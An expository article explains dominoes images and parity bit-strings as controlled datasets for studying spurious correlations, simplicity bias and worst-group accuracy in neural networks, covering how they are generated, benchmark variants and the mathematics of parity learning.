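# Dominoes and Parity Datasets for Studying Spurious Correlation and Shortcut Learning

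## Spurious correlation, shortcuts and the reasons for generating data

Dominoes and parity datasets are artificial training sets that researchers use to study how neural networks respond to misleading patterns in data. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds in most training examples but isn't what makes the answer correct. A network that learns this link can score well in ordinary tests and then fail when the link weakens or reverses. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but would then misclassify a cow on a beach.

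In real photographs of cows, nobody knows exactly how often grass appears, what else appears with it, or how much easier it is to detect than a cow. Dominoes and parity data remove these unknowns. A dominoes image joins two pictures, one easy to classify and one hard. A parity example is a string of bits, and its label is the product of a chosen few of them. In both, the experimenter decides how often an easy cue agrees with the label.

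### A digit that gives the answer away

An example training set has 10,000 images, half showing a car and half a truck. Each image also contains a handwritten digit, 0 or 1. The task is to name the vehicle, but 95% of the cars appear with a 0 and 95% of the trucks with a 1. Several papers use a nearly identical set. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) paired cars and trucks with digits at agreement rates of 95%, 99% and 100%, and *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used 95%.

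The vehicle and the digit are the two *latent factors* here, meaning variables that the program generating the data draws first and then displays in the input. The vehicle is the *core factor*, because it defines the label. (Other papers write "invariant", "robust" or "causal" for the same thing.) The digit is the *spurious factor*: it agrees with the label in most training examples but does not define it. The share of examples in which the two agree is the *correlation strength*, written λ. At λ = 0.5 the digit carries no information about the vehicle, and at λ = 1 it gives the vehicle away every time. In this example λ = 0.95, which produces four groups of images:

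| | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,750 (majority) | 250 (minority) | 5,000 |
| Truck | 250 (minority) | 4,750 (majority) | 5,000 |

The *majority groups* are those in which the factors agree, and the *minority groups* those in which they disagree.

A model that ignores the vehicle and answers "car" for every 0 and "truck" for every 1 scores 95% on new images with the same mix. On a balanced test set, where all four groups are the same size, it scores 50%, which is chance. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups, is 0% because it labels every car with a 1 as a truck. Such a rule is a *shortcut*, meaning it works on the training distribution but fails when the spurious factor no longer matches the label.

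The 95% score is misleading because a second model that looks only at the vehicle, and gets 5% of the images wrong in every group, would also score 95% on the ordinary test but would keep that score on the balanced one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by the position. Testing on images of the same kind cannot show which rule a network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects, a small standard network did no better than random guessing, so it had learned the position.

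### Why training does not rule the shortcut out

*Standard training*, also known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network's weights to reduce the average loss over the training examples, with no correction for groups. The minority groups make up only 5% of the 10,000 training images, so a model that used only the digit would misclassify 500 of them, while a model that recognised vehicles perfectly would misclassify none. Because recognising the vehicle gives a slightly lower average loss, the reason networks so often rely on the digit instead must lie in how they reach a low loss.

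Part of the explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the factor that is easiest to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sorting pictures of white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour gets nearly everything right except polar bears, and it needs only a simple decision boundary. A classifier that uses shape could be almost perfect, but its boundary would be far more complicated.

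A large network can also use the digit and still reach zero training error, by memorising the few images on which the digit misleads. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) documented near-perfect training accuracy alongside poor performance on rare groups in Waterbirds, a dataset made for the paper by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. After standard training, the network classified every training image correctly in all four groups, but its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average and only 60.0% in the worst group.

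Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the task as well as the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that if a model were asked to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. The survey also distinguishes two sources of correlations, both of which a model can exploit. Some correlations exist in the world (waterbirds really are found on water more often), while others come from how people collect data, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

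*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one class, which requires at least some minority examples. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a perfect correlation can still be spurious. The objection seems right, and it matters for dominoes because some versions of the data have λ = 1. In those versions the minority groups are empty, so the training examples contain no evidence about which half of the image is the task, and only the experimenter's intention determines this. The training data therefore cannot correct a model that reads the digit, whereas at λ = 0.95 the model has 500 counterexamples to learn from.

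### What natural data leave unclear

In a well-known example of a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Nobody could tell this from the low score alone, because different scanners or patients could also have lowered accuracy, so somebody had to suspect the token before anyone could check it.

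Natural datasets usually come with labels for the answer and seldom for anything else. Ye and colleagues note that the spurious attribute is typically unknown. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) shows how much work it takes to identify one. The project collected errors by vision-language models (systems that take both images and text), and people and models together proposed the cue behind each error, which left 194 cases. To verify the causes, even this study of natural errors had to generate artificial images, twenty per case and 3,880 in all.

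Cues also often occur together. A street scene may have tarmac, buildings and a traffic light, and a model that fails in the countryside could have been using any or all of them. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses the UrbanCars image set, in which both the background and an accompanying object correlate with the label. Adding the second cue raises the number of groups from four to eight, and every further yes-or-no cue doubles it again. Ten cues would give 2,048 groups, most of them probably empty in any real collection. Current systems are also affected by this complication. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 publicly available models and found that the association between training-set size and worst-group accuracy weakened from 0.59 to 0.41 as the biases in the test became more complex.

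Even when researchers know the cue and its frequency, they rarely know how hard it is to learn compared with the core factor. This makes simplicity bias hard to test, because it is a claim about relative difficulty. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) combined several image collections in dominoes fashion and concluded that spurious features did harm only when they were easier than the core feature. On a natural dataset, that comparison is mostly guesswork. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, acknowledge that the literature has no canonical definition of an easy or a difficult feature. Models may also use shortcuts for reasons other than ease. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that the relevant features may be noisier than the spurious ones, in which case the shortcut is the better predictor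 and using it is consistent with the training objective.

Generating data also lets researchers control the number of examples in each group. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used to predict hair colour, has 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men, and researchers cannot produce more of these on demand. The smallest training group in Waterbirds has 56 images, but Sagawa and colleagues could give each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the test set. They say this was possible only because they controlled how the images were made.

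### What a generator fixes

A generator is a program that picks the factors at random and then produces an input from them. For the cars and trucks, it first picks a vehicle, which fixes the label, and then a digit that agrees with the vehicle with probability λ. It then picks a random photograph of that vehicle and a random image of that digit and joins them. The experimenter therefore knows both factors for every example, and no third cue links the two halves, because they are connected only through λ. For testing, the same program runs with λ = 0.5 and can produce as many examples of each group as its stock of pictures allows, or an unlimited number if the inputs are bits.

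The main advantage of generating data is that an experimenter can change one setting and keep the rest fixed. If a network recognises vehicles well at λ = 0.75 and badly at λ = 0.99, with the same pictures and training procedure, the stronger correlation is responsible. In natural data, a stronger correlation would usually come with different images, different group sizes and other cues.

A very small example shows how far this can go. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses inputs with just two informative numbers. One equals the label y (+1 or −1) multiplied by a core strength β_c. The other equals a spurious attribute a (also +1 or −1) multiplied by a spurious strength β_s, and a agrees with y with probability λ. The paper derives a condition under which simplicity bias sets in for a linear model:

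β_s(2λ − 1) > β_c

The factor 2λ − 1 is the average value of a times y. If both weights start at zero, the left side is proportional to the initial growth rate of the weight on the spurious number, and the right side to that of the core weight. For the spurious weight to grow faster at first, the spurious signal needs to be about 1.11 times as strong as the core signal at λ = 0.95, and twice as strong at λ = 0.75. In the paper's experiments across a range of strengths and agreement rates, the trained model's behaviour changed at the boundary given by the formula. No natural dataset would allow that check, because β_s and β_c can't be measured from photographs. However, a linear model with two informative inputs is very different from a network that processes photographs, and how much carries over is a question for later.

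Generators also differ in how much control they give the experimenter. Barsbey and colleagues distinguish synthetic data, such as parity strings, from semi-synthetic data, such as dominoes, which combine fairly realistic inputs with decent control. Synthetic data give total control over the agreement rate and a clear definition of simple and complex. In dominoes, an experimenter makes the core factor harder by choosing a harder collection of pictures. This gives a plausible ranking of the factors by difficulty but doesn't measure how much they differ.

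### From coloured digits to strings of bits

Early benchmarks controlled the strength of the spurious correlation but mostly left the difficulty of learning each feature to intuition. For Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the handwritten digits of the standard MNIST dataset red or green, so that colour agreed with a two-way label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape could predict the label only 75% of the time and colour was the better predictor in training. A model trained in the standard way scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. Waterbirds, from the same year, used real photographs in which the bird always determined the label, and placed 95% of each kind of bird on its matching background.

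Colour predicted the label better than the digit did in Colored MNIST, so that result can be explained without a simplicity bias. In 2020, Shah and colleagues removed this difference in accuracy with the first dominoes set. They stacked an MNIST digit on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, always pairing zero with an automobile and one with a truck. Both halves predicted the label perfectly, so if a network relied on the digit, greater accuracy could not be the reason. Their set had 50,000 training images. The name came later, when *Agree to Disagree* (2022) called its joined images "Dominoes". That paper also made a version with pictures of coats and dresses in place of vehicles. Later sets often let the correlation fall below 1. In the one that *HSFM* (2026) uses, 3,592 training cars are paired with a 0 and 398 with a 1, so λ for cars is about 0.90.

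Meanwhile, other researchers removed the images. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two input bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) published six small linear problems in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, including a numerical version of the cows and camels. Their test sets shuffle the spurious numbers at random across examples, so only a model that ignores them can reach the lowest error. None of the three recent methods they tried passed all six tests. Reductions like these make the correlation easy to analyse, but they lack a core factor that takes real computation to work out, since one bit is as easy to read as another.

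In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) criticized Waterbirds, dominoes and Colored MNIST for being constructed in an "ad-hoc manner", which made the complexity of their spurious features hard to justify. In their own Boolean data, the core feature and the spurious feature are each a function of a separate set of bits, and the remaining bits are noise. When these functions are parities, which multiply bits valued +1 or −1, the experimenter can make a feature harder to learn by adding bits to the product. For example, an easy spurious feature might multiply four bits and the core feature ten. Qiu and colleagues report that networks learn the Boolean data in much the same pattern as the image datasets, and on that basis they propose it as a stand-in for them.

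Researchers now use the two families together. Barsbey and colleagues ran their learning-rate experiments on Qiu's parity data and on a dominoes set that they extended to all ten classes of digit and photograph. Older benchmarks also remain in use. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tests its methods on generated vectors, Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. The design has also spread beyond classification. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Its artificial responses each have a core vector and a spurious vector, and the judgements depend only on a hidden quality score, not on the spurious vector.

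## Dominoes images: how they are built and what can be set

A dominoes image consists of two pictures placed edge to edge, like the halves of a domino tile, each taken from an existing dataset. The basic construction takes only a few lines of code. Since 2020, researchers have changed almost every part of it, including which half defines the label and how many other cues a model could use instead.

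### The original digits and vehicles

Shah and colleagues took their simple images from MNIST (28×28 greyscale handwritten digits) and their complex ones from CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour photographs). Zeros always appear above automobiles (class −1), and ones above trucks (class +1).

To match the digits to the colour photographs, Shah and colleagues first added a black border to bring each digit up to 32×32 pixels. They then copied each pixel's single greyscale value into the three channels (red, green and blue) that a colour photograph uses. Stacking the two pictures gives a 3×64×32 array (three channels, 64 rows and 32 columns), or 6,144 numbers per image, half from each picture.

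This pairing holds in all 50,000 training images and all 10,000 test images, so λ = 1 throughout and nothing in the data marks the vehicle as the core factor. Shah and colleagues also built one version with the digits 1 and 4 and another with airplanes and ships, and their main findings held on both.

The dataset description does not explain how the training set reached 50,000 images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class, so automobiles and trucks together supply only 10,000. Each photograph probably appears about five times, with different digits. The size of the test set fits this, since 2,000 test photographs used five times each would give 10,000 images.

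A close relative of the dataset, released by Damien Teney and colleagues in 2021, certainly reuses pictures. Their documentation is reproduced on the *Collages dataset* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software. Their program picks every component at random from its source collection and makes 51,200 training images from the same two classes of vehicle. Shah's figures of 50,000 and 10,000 may instead be the sizes of the full CIFAR-10 training and test sets. Either way, Shah's training set can't contain more than 10,000 different vehicles.

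### Letting the digit disagree

Later versions make the vehicle the core factor by allowing the digit to be wrong. The recipe for one image is as follows:

1. Choose "car" or "truck" with equal probability and pick a random photograph of that vehicle. This choice is the label.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below λ, the two factors will agree; otherwise they will disagree.
3. If they agree, pick a random image of the matching digit (0 for a car, 1 for a truck). If they disagree, pick the other digit.
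4. Pad the digit, copy it into three channels and stack it with the photograph.
5. Save the image together with its label and its digit, so that the group of every example is on record.

Suppose λ = 0.9 and the program has picked a truck. If the random number is 0.63, the truck gets a 1 and joins a majority group. If it is 0.94, the truck gets a 0 and joins a minority group, but its label is still "truck".

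Papers often describe λ = 0.9 as a "90% correlation", but this figure is an agreement rate. The statistical correlation coefficient for two equally common classes is 2λ − 1, or 0.8 here. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* also uses the agreement rate, so it lists balanced data as having a spurious correlation of 50%.

The group sizes in *HSFM*, a 2026 paper on a method for correcting classifiers, closely match this recipe. Its training set has 3,990 vehicles of each kind. The second column below shows the expected group sizes for λ = 0.9.

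| Group | Expected at λ = 0.9 | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with 0 | 3,591 | 3,592 | 500 | 490 |
| Car with 1 | 399 | 398 | 499 | 490 |
| Truck with 0 | 399 | 398 | 499 | 490 |
| Truck with 1 | 3,591 | 3,592 | 500 | 490 |

The program probably fixed the number of disagreeing images in each class in advance. If it had drawn each car's digit separately, as in step 2, the number of disagreeing cars would typically differ from the expected 399 by about 19, but both classes have exactly 398. Fixing the counts is sensible because two datasets built with the same λ then have the same number of counterexamples.

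The training and validation columns of the table together contain 4,989 cars, just under the 5,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, so this version seems to use each photograph once. In the test column, 980 images contain a zero, which is exactly the number of zeros in MNIST's test set. The number of available digits apparently limited the size of the Dominoes test set.

The validation groups are almost equal in size, although the training groups are not. *Last Layer Re-Training* likewise held back 20% of its training data as a set with equal groups. At λ = 1 the minority groups are empty, so the experimenter can't select such a set from finished training images. The experimenter has to set aside some source pictures first and join them with λ = 0.5.

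### How hard each half is

Changing the classes shown in either half makes that half easier or harder to classify. *Last Layer Re-Training* kept the digits 0 and 1 on top as the spurious factor and tried three core factors underneath: the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cars and trucks from CIFAR-10. A linear rule can separate zeros from ones, and counting white pixels helps because a one usually has fewer. Sevens and nines look more alike. Photographs of vehicles vary in colour, angle and background, which are all irrelevant to the label.

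An experimenter can also swap the roles of the halves, so that the digit defines the label and the vehicle only correlates with it. *Last Layer Re-Training* made a similar swap with Waterbirds by making the background the prediction target instead of the bird. In dominoes, the swap requires a different choice in step 1 but no new pictures. The core factor is then the one that is easy to learn.

Shah and colleagues measured difficulty exactly, but for a different kind of data: artificial sets of numbers in which each input coordinate separates the classes in its own way. A "linear" coordinate puts one class between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. A "k-slab" coordinate places the classes in k alternating bands, or slabs, along the line. With three slabs, one class occupies the middle and the other both sides. Shah and colleagues define the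 simplicity of a coordinate as the smallest number of linear pieces that a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy. A k-slab coordinate needs k − 1 pieces, so five slabs need four.

They then describe the MNIST half as corresponding to the linear coordinate and the CIFAR half to the slabs. This is an analogy, since they report no number of pieces for telling a car from a truck, and it is hard to see how anyone would count them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the field lacks a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and that researchers turned to "semi-synthetic" sets such as MNIST-CIFAR because features are easier to define there. Joining two pictures settles what the two features are, but how much they differ in difficulty remains a matter of judgement.

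One experiment in *Last Layer Re-Training* gives a rough idea of the distance. It trained a network only to tell 0 from 1, then retrained only its final layer to classify the lower pictures. Accuracy was 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles, where guessing gives 50%. Classifying the vehicles clearly takes features that the network did not learn from the digits. But these figures measure how useful digit features are for another task, which isn't quite the same as how hard that task is to learn from scratch.

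### Correlation strength and number of classes

The correlation strength is the easiest setting to change. *Last Layer Re-Training* uses 95%, 99% and 100%, which would leave 400, 80 and no counterexamples in a training set of 8,000 images.

Raising λ in a dataset of fixed size makes the digit a better predictor and also reduces the number of minority examples from which a network could learn not to rely on the digit. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to change the dataset size as well. For example, 8,000 images at λ = 0.99 and 1,600 images at λ = 0.95 both contain 80 minority examples. However, the smaller set also has far fewer vehicles to learn from, which complicates the comparison.

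With more than two classes, the factors can disagree in more than one way. *Last Layer Re-Training* handles this in a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours, where an image gets its class's own colour with a set probability and otherwise one of the four remaining colours at random. The same rule works for dominoes. With K classes, the factors are unrelated when the agreement rate λ is 1/K, so a rate of 0.5 means no relation for two classes but a strong correlation for ten.

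The number of groups also grows, from four to K². The ten-class dominoes that Barsbey and colleagues used have 100 possible combinations of digit and photograph, ten in which the factors agree and 90 in which they don't. In a set of 50,000 images with λ = 0.95 and the disagreements spread evenly, each minority group would contain about 28 images. Worst-group accuracy also becomes harder to measure. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test photographs per class, so a balanced test set that used each one once would have 100 images per group. Worst-group accuracy would then be the lowest of 100 rather noisy estimates, and some group would probably score badly by chance.

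### Colour and four-block collages

A dominoes image can carry more than one misleading cue. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, place a CIFAR-10 photograph on top and a red or green picture from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST below. The photograph determines the label. Both the colour of the lower picture and its style (digit or clothing) correlate with that label, independently of each other. Style agrees with it in 75% of cases, while the agreement rate of colour varies between experiments. At 95% for colour, the training images divide as follows:

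| Style | Colour | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 71.25% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 23.75% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 3.75% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 1.25% |

In a set of 10,000, only 125 images would contradict both cues. Ghaznavi and colleagues built the dataset to imitate a common problem in which developers know about one shortcut but not another. They provide style labels during training and model selection but withhold colour labels until the final test. A method that balances the data by style therefore leaves colour correlated with the class label.

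Teney and colleagues' collages each contain four pictures, or blocks. According to Ecosyste.ms, the blocks show a 0 or 1 from MNIST, an automobile or truck from CIFAR-10, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and a 0 or 1 from SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. All four blocks agree with the label in every training image, so none is the core factor. In each of the four test sets of 10,240 collages, only one block still follows the label, while the other three vary at random. A model that uses only the MNIST digit should do well on one test set and score about 50% on the other three.

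The collages also remove some incidental differences between the halves of the original images. In Shah's version, colour and a black border distinguish the photograph from the digit, whereas Teney and colleagues convert all their pictures to greyscale. They also offer a version with the blocks in random order, so that researchers can check whether a method depends on knowing where each picture is. The collages they distribute are only 16×16 pixels each, to make experiments fast. Shrinking a photograph and removing its colour probably makes the vehicle harder to recognise, so telling cars from trucks is not the same task here as in the original.

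### Limits of joined pictures

The vehicle always determines the label, but no network recognises it perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained GoogLeNet, a standard image network, on the automobiles and trucks alone, and it reached 95.4% test accuracy. Predicting from the digit alone gives an accuracy of λ on new images with the same mix as the training set. So the digit and the vehicle are about equally good predictors in practice at λ = 0.95, and the digit is better at 0.99. This weakens the original argument that accuracy can't explain a network's preference for the digit. The objection has limits, because the 95.4% depends on the network and the training procedure, and a large network can fit its training images perfectly using either half of the image.

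The practical remedy is to measure the best accuracy a model could be expected to reach. *Last Layer Re-Training* did this by training a separate model on images with the top half blacked out and reporting its accuracy. Teney and colleagues provide four extra training sets for the same purpose, one per block. Without this measurement, readers can't tell whether a worst-group accuracy of 90% on vehicles is well below the maximum or close to it.

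Source pictures are also scarce. The program can pair 5,000 cars with nearly 6,000 zeros in almost 30 million ways, but a large network can still memorise the 5,000 cars. Reusing pictures also changes the task. If a car appears five times at λ = 0.9, there is a 41% chance that at least one copy carries the wrong digit. The network may then see the same photograph with a 0 and with a 1, both labelled "car", which is direct evidence that the digit doesn't matter. When each photograph appears only once, as it seems to in *HSFM*, the network can't make that comparison and can memorise the images with the wrong digit one by one. Two datasets with the same λ could differ in difficulty for this reason alone, so papers should report how often they reuse each picture.

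The most artificial property of dominoes is that the halves never overlap. Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, distinguish spurious *parts* of an image, such as the background behind a bird, from spurious *attributes* of the object itself, such as the colour of a digit in Colored MNIST. Dominoes have spurious parts but no spurious attributes. Even the colour in Ghaznavi's version belongs to the lower picture, not to the photograph that defines the label. The *Decompose-and-Compose* method cuts images into relevant and irrelevant regions and recombines them, which suits dominoes very well because a straight line separates the two regions. The paper acknowledges that CelebA is a poorer fit, because the volume of a person's hair correlates with its colour and no cut can separate them.

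Dominoes can also put a method at an unfair disadvantage. *HSFM* reports that a competing method, which uses an image generator to produce the missing minority examples, has trouble with dominoes because they are synthetic and low-resolution. That method did better than *HSFM* on MetaShift, a set of ordinary photographs of cats and dogs. A poor result on dominoes may therefore be due largely to the unusual images rather than to how the method handles spurious correlations.

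### Datasets that share a name

Papers use "Dominoes" for several different datasets. The table includes Shah's original, which had a different name.

| Source | Top half | Bottom half | What determines the label | λ in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | MNIST 0 or 1 | CIFAR-10 automobile or truck | Either half (they always agree) | 1 |
| *Last Layer Re-Training* | MNIST 0 or 1 | MNIST 7 or 9, Fashion-MNIST coat or dress, or CIFAR-10 car or truck | Bottom half | 0.95, 0.99 or 1 |
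| Ghaznavi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photograph | Red or green picture from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Top half | 0.75 for style; varied for colour |
| *HSFM* | CIFAR-10 car or truck | MNIST 0 or 1 | Top half | About 0.90 |

The position of the halves probably matters least, because most of these networks apply the same filters across the whole image. The other differences can change a score a lot. A network has about a tenth as many counterexamples at λ = 0.99 as at λ = 0.90, and telling coats from dresses is an easier core task than telling vehicles apart. *Last Layer Re-Training* trained a small network from random weights, while *HSFM* used a larger one pretrained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs.

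Reported scores can differ even when the set-up is nominally the same. *HSFM* follows the experimental settings of *Decompose-and-Compose* and copies several of its results for comparison. Both papers used the same pre-trained network, yet *Decompose-and-Compose* reports a worst-group accuracy of 72.8% after standard training on Dominoes, while *HSFM* reports 78.6%. This 5.8-point gap is much larger than the 1.2-point lead of *HSFM*'s method over that of *Decompose-and-Compose* (90.4% to 89.2%).

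## Parity data: labels computed from strings of bits

Parity data replace the two pictures of a dominoes image with strings of bits, so the experimenter can set the difficulty of each factor by choosing a whole number. The strings look nothing like photographs, but the experimenter can calculate every probability in the data exactly.

### Why parity is hard

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare parity to a light bulb with n switches. Only k of the switches affect the bulb, and flipping any one of those k always changes whether the bulb is on. The task is to find the k switches from many random settings of all n, each shown with the resulting state of the bulb.

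In the mathematical version, each switch is a bit with the value +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k chosen bits. The product is −1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. This product is a *parity function*, and k is its *degree*. When k = 2, it is exclusive-or (XOR), up to a change of sign.

Knowing only some of the chosen bits does not help a learner predict the label. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner knows x₁ and x₂. The third bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the label is too, and the learner can only guess. The same holds for any incomplete set, so a learner that has found nine of the ten bits in a degree-ten parity still scores 50%. By contrast, a network classifying photographs of cars and trucks will probably beat chance even if it has learned only that trucks tend to be taller.

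Since there is no partial success to build on, a natural measure of difficulty is the number of sets a learner might have to try. A 20-bit string contains 4,845 sets of four bits and 184,756 sets of ten. Above ten the count falls again, so by this measure a higher degree makes the problem harder only up to half the length of the string. Paren (2026) avoids this in *Sometimes less is more* by fixing the degree at half the length and lengthening the string to raise the difficulty.

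Finding the right set of bits is hard because it takes a lot of computation, not because it takes a lot of data. A wrong set of ten bits gives the right label on half of all strings, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 25 random examples, the expected number of wrong sets left is below 0.01. Edelman and colleagues estimate that roughly k log n examples are needed. But for methods that can tolerate some wrong labels, researchers believe the computation grows as n^(ck) for some constant c, which is not much better than trying every set.

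If all the labels are correct, algebra solves the problem quickly. With the bits recoded as 0s and 1s, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and n independent examples determine the hidden set. Neural networks instead learn by gradient training, which adjusts the weights according to averages over many examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that such an average contains almost no information about a parity unless the quantity being averaged is already aligned with the hidden set.

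Edelman and colleagues prove a limit of this kind. They consider a network with r weights, trained for T updates with gradients that are accurate to within τ. Writing C(n, k) for the number of sets of k bits among n, the condition for failure is:

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ C(n, k)

When the inequality holds, for at least one parity, the training run is statistically independent of the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ. A larger network, longer training or more precise gradients can each raise the left side above the limit.

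This theorem is informative for long strings but not for the short ones used in most experiments. Qiu and colleagues mainly use networks with 100 hidden units, which have at least 2,000 weights on 20-bit strings. For a ten-bit parity, the right side of the inequality is 92,378, and the left side exceeds that within 50 updates for such a network, even with very imprecise gradients. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out success at this size, and the networks eventually learn ten-bit parities. The theorem is a reason to expect that degree matters, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters at 20 bits.

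### Core, spurious and irrelevant bits

Qiu and colleagues divide each string into three blocks. A function f_c computes the label from the c core bits, and a separate function f_s computes the spurious factor from the s spurious bits. Both functions return +1 or −1. The remaining u bits are irrelevant. A typical parity experiment has ten core bits, four spurious bits and six irrelevant bits.

Let D_same be the uniform distribution over all strings on which f_c and f_s agree, and D_diff the uniform distribution over all strings on which they disagree. The training distribution mixes the two:

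D_λ = λ D_same + (1 − λ) D_diff

Strings from D_same form the majority groups and strings from D_diff the minority groups. When both functions are parities, a program can draw one example as follows:

1. Draw all n bits independently, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply the core bits. The result is the label.
3. Decide at random whether the two factors should agree (probability λ) or disagree, as in the dominoes recipe.
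4. Multiply the spurious bits. If the result does not stand in the required relation to the label, flip one spurious bit, which reverses the product.
5. Save the string together with its label and its spurious parity.

The smallest interesting examples need only a few bits. Suppose that the label is x₁x₂x₃, the spurious factor is x₄x₅, there are no irrelevant bits and λ = 0.9. Here are two of the 32 possible strings:

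| Core bits | Label | Spurious bits | Spurious parity | Group | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1 | +1 | −1, −1 | +1 | Majority | 0.9/16 ≈ 5.6% |
| +1, −1, −1 | +1 | +1, −1 | −1 | Minority | 0.1/16 ≈ 0.6% |

The strings differ only in x₄ and have the same label. A model that multiplies the two spurious bits classifies the majority string correctly but misclassifies the minority string.

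Twenty bits allow 1,048,576 different strings. Qiu and colleagues draw 10,000 new examples per epoch (their unit of training time), so after about 105 epochs they have drawn as many examples as there are strings. They also train on fixed sets, such as one of 20,000 examples, about 2,000 of which would be minority examples at λ = 0.9.

Other papers use the same design with different settings and notation. Barsbey and colleagues use more core bits than spurious bits and let the two parities disagree in 10% of training examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) reduces the core factor to two bits and the spurious factor to one. It defines λ as the share of minority examples, so a λ of 0.1 there corresponds to 0.9 here. Paren allows any number of parity features in separate blocks, each with its own rate of agreement with the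 label, so no feature has to predict the label perfectly.

### Two identities

Qiu and colleagues show that the training distribution can also be written as a mixture of uniform data and agreeing data. With U for the uniform distribution over all strings, the identity is:

D_λ = 2(1 − λ) U + (2λ − 1) D_same

To derive it, split the weight λ on D_same into (2λ − 1) and (1 − λ). This gives:

D_λ = (2λ − 1) D_same + (1 − λ)(D_same + D_diff)

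The two functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so U is an equal mixture of D_same and D_diff, and D_same + D_diff = 2U. Substituting 2U into the last term gives the identity. (The proof in the paper's appendix begins with 1 − 2λ in place of 2λ − 1. This must be a misprint, because the weights would then not add up to 1.)

At λ = 0.9, the identity describes a dataset in which the factors are linked and always agree in 80% of the examples, while the other 20% are completely random. Half of the random examples agree by chance, which brings the total agreement rate to 90%.

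The same 80% is the correlation coefficient between the two factors, which follows the formula 2λ − 1 here as it does in dominoes. The mixture shows why. The label times the spurious parity averages 0 on the uniform part of the data, where the two are unrelated, and 1 on the agreeing part, so the overall average is:

2(1 − λ) × 0 + (2λ − 1) × 1 = 2λ − 1

Products of only some of the spurious bits have no correlation with the label. In the five-bit example, x₄ alone is unrelated to the label on the uniform part. On the agreeing part, the label equals x₄x₅, so the label times x₄ is x₅ (because x₄ times itself is 1), and x₅ averages zero. For a longer spurious parity, multiplying the label by some but not all of the spurious bits leaves the product of the missing bits, which also averages zero.

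The correlation with the label also cancels to zero for products of only some of the core bits, and for products that mix core and spurious bits. Of the 31 possible products of five bits, only x₁x₂x₃ (correlation 1) and x₄x₅ (correlation 0.8) correlate with the label. In dominoes, by contrast, many single pixels are informative. The centre of the digit picture is usually dark for a zero and bright for a one, so a network can start using the digit before it recognises the whole shape.

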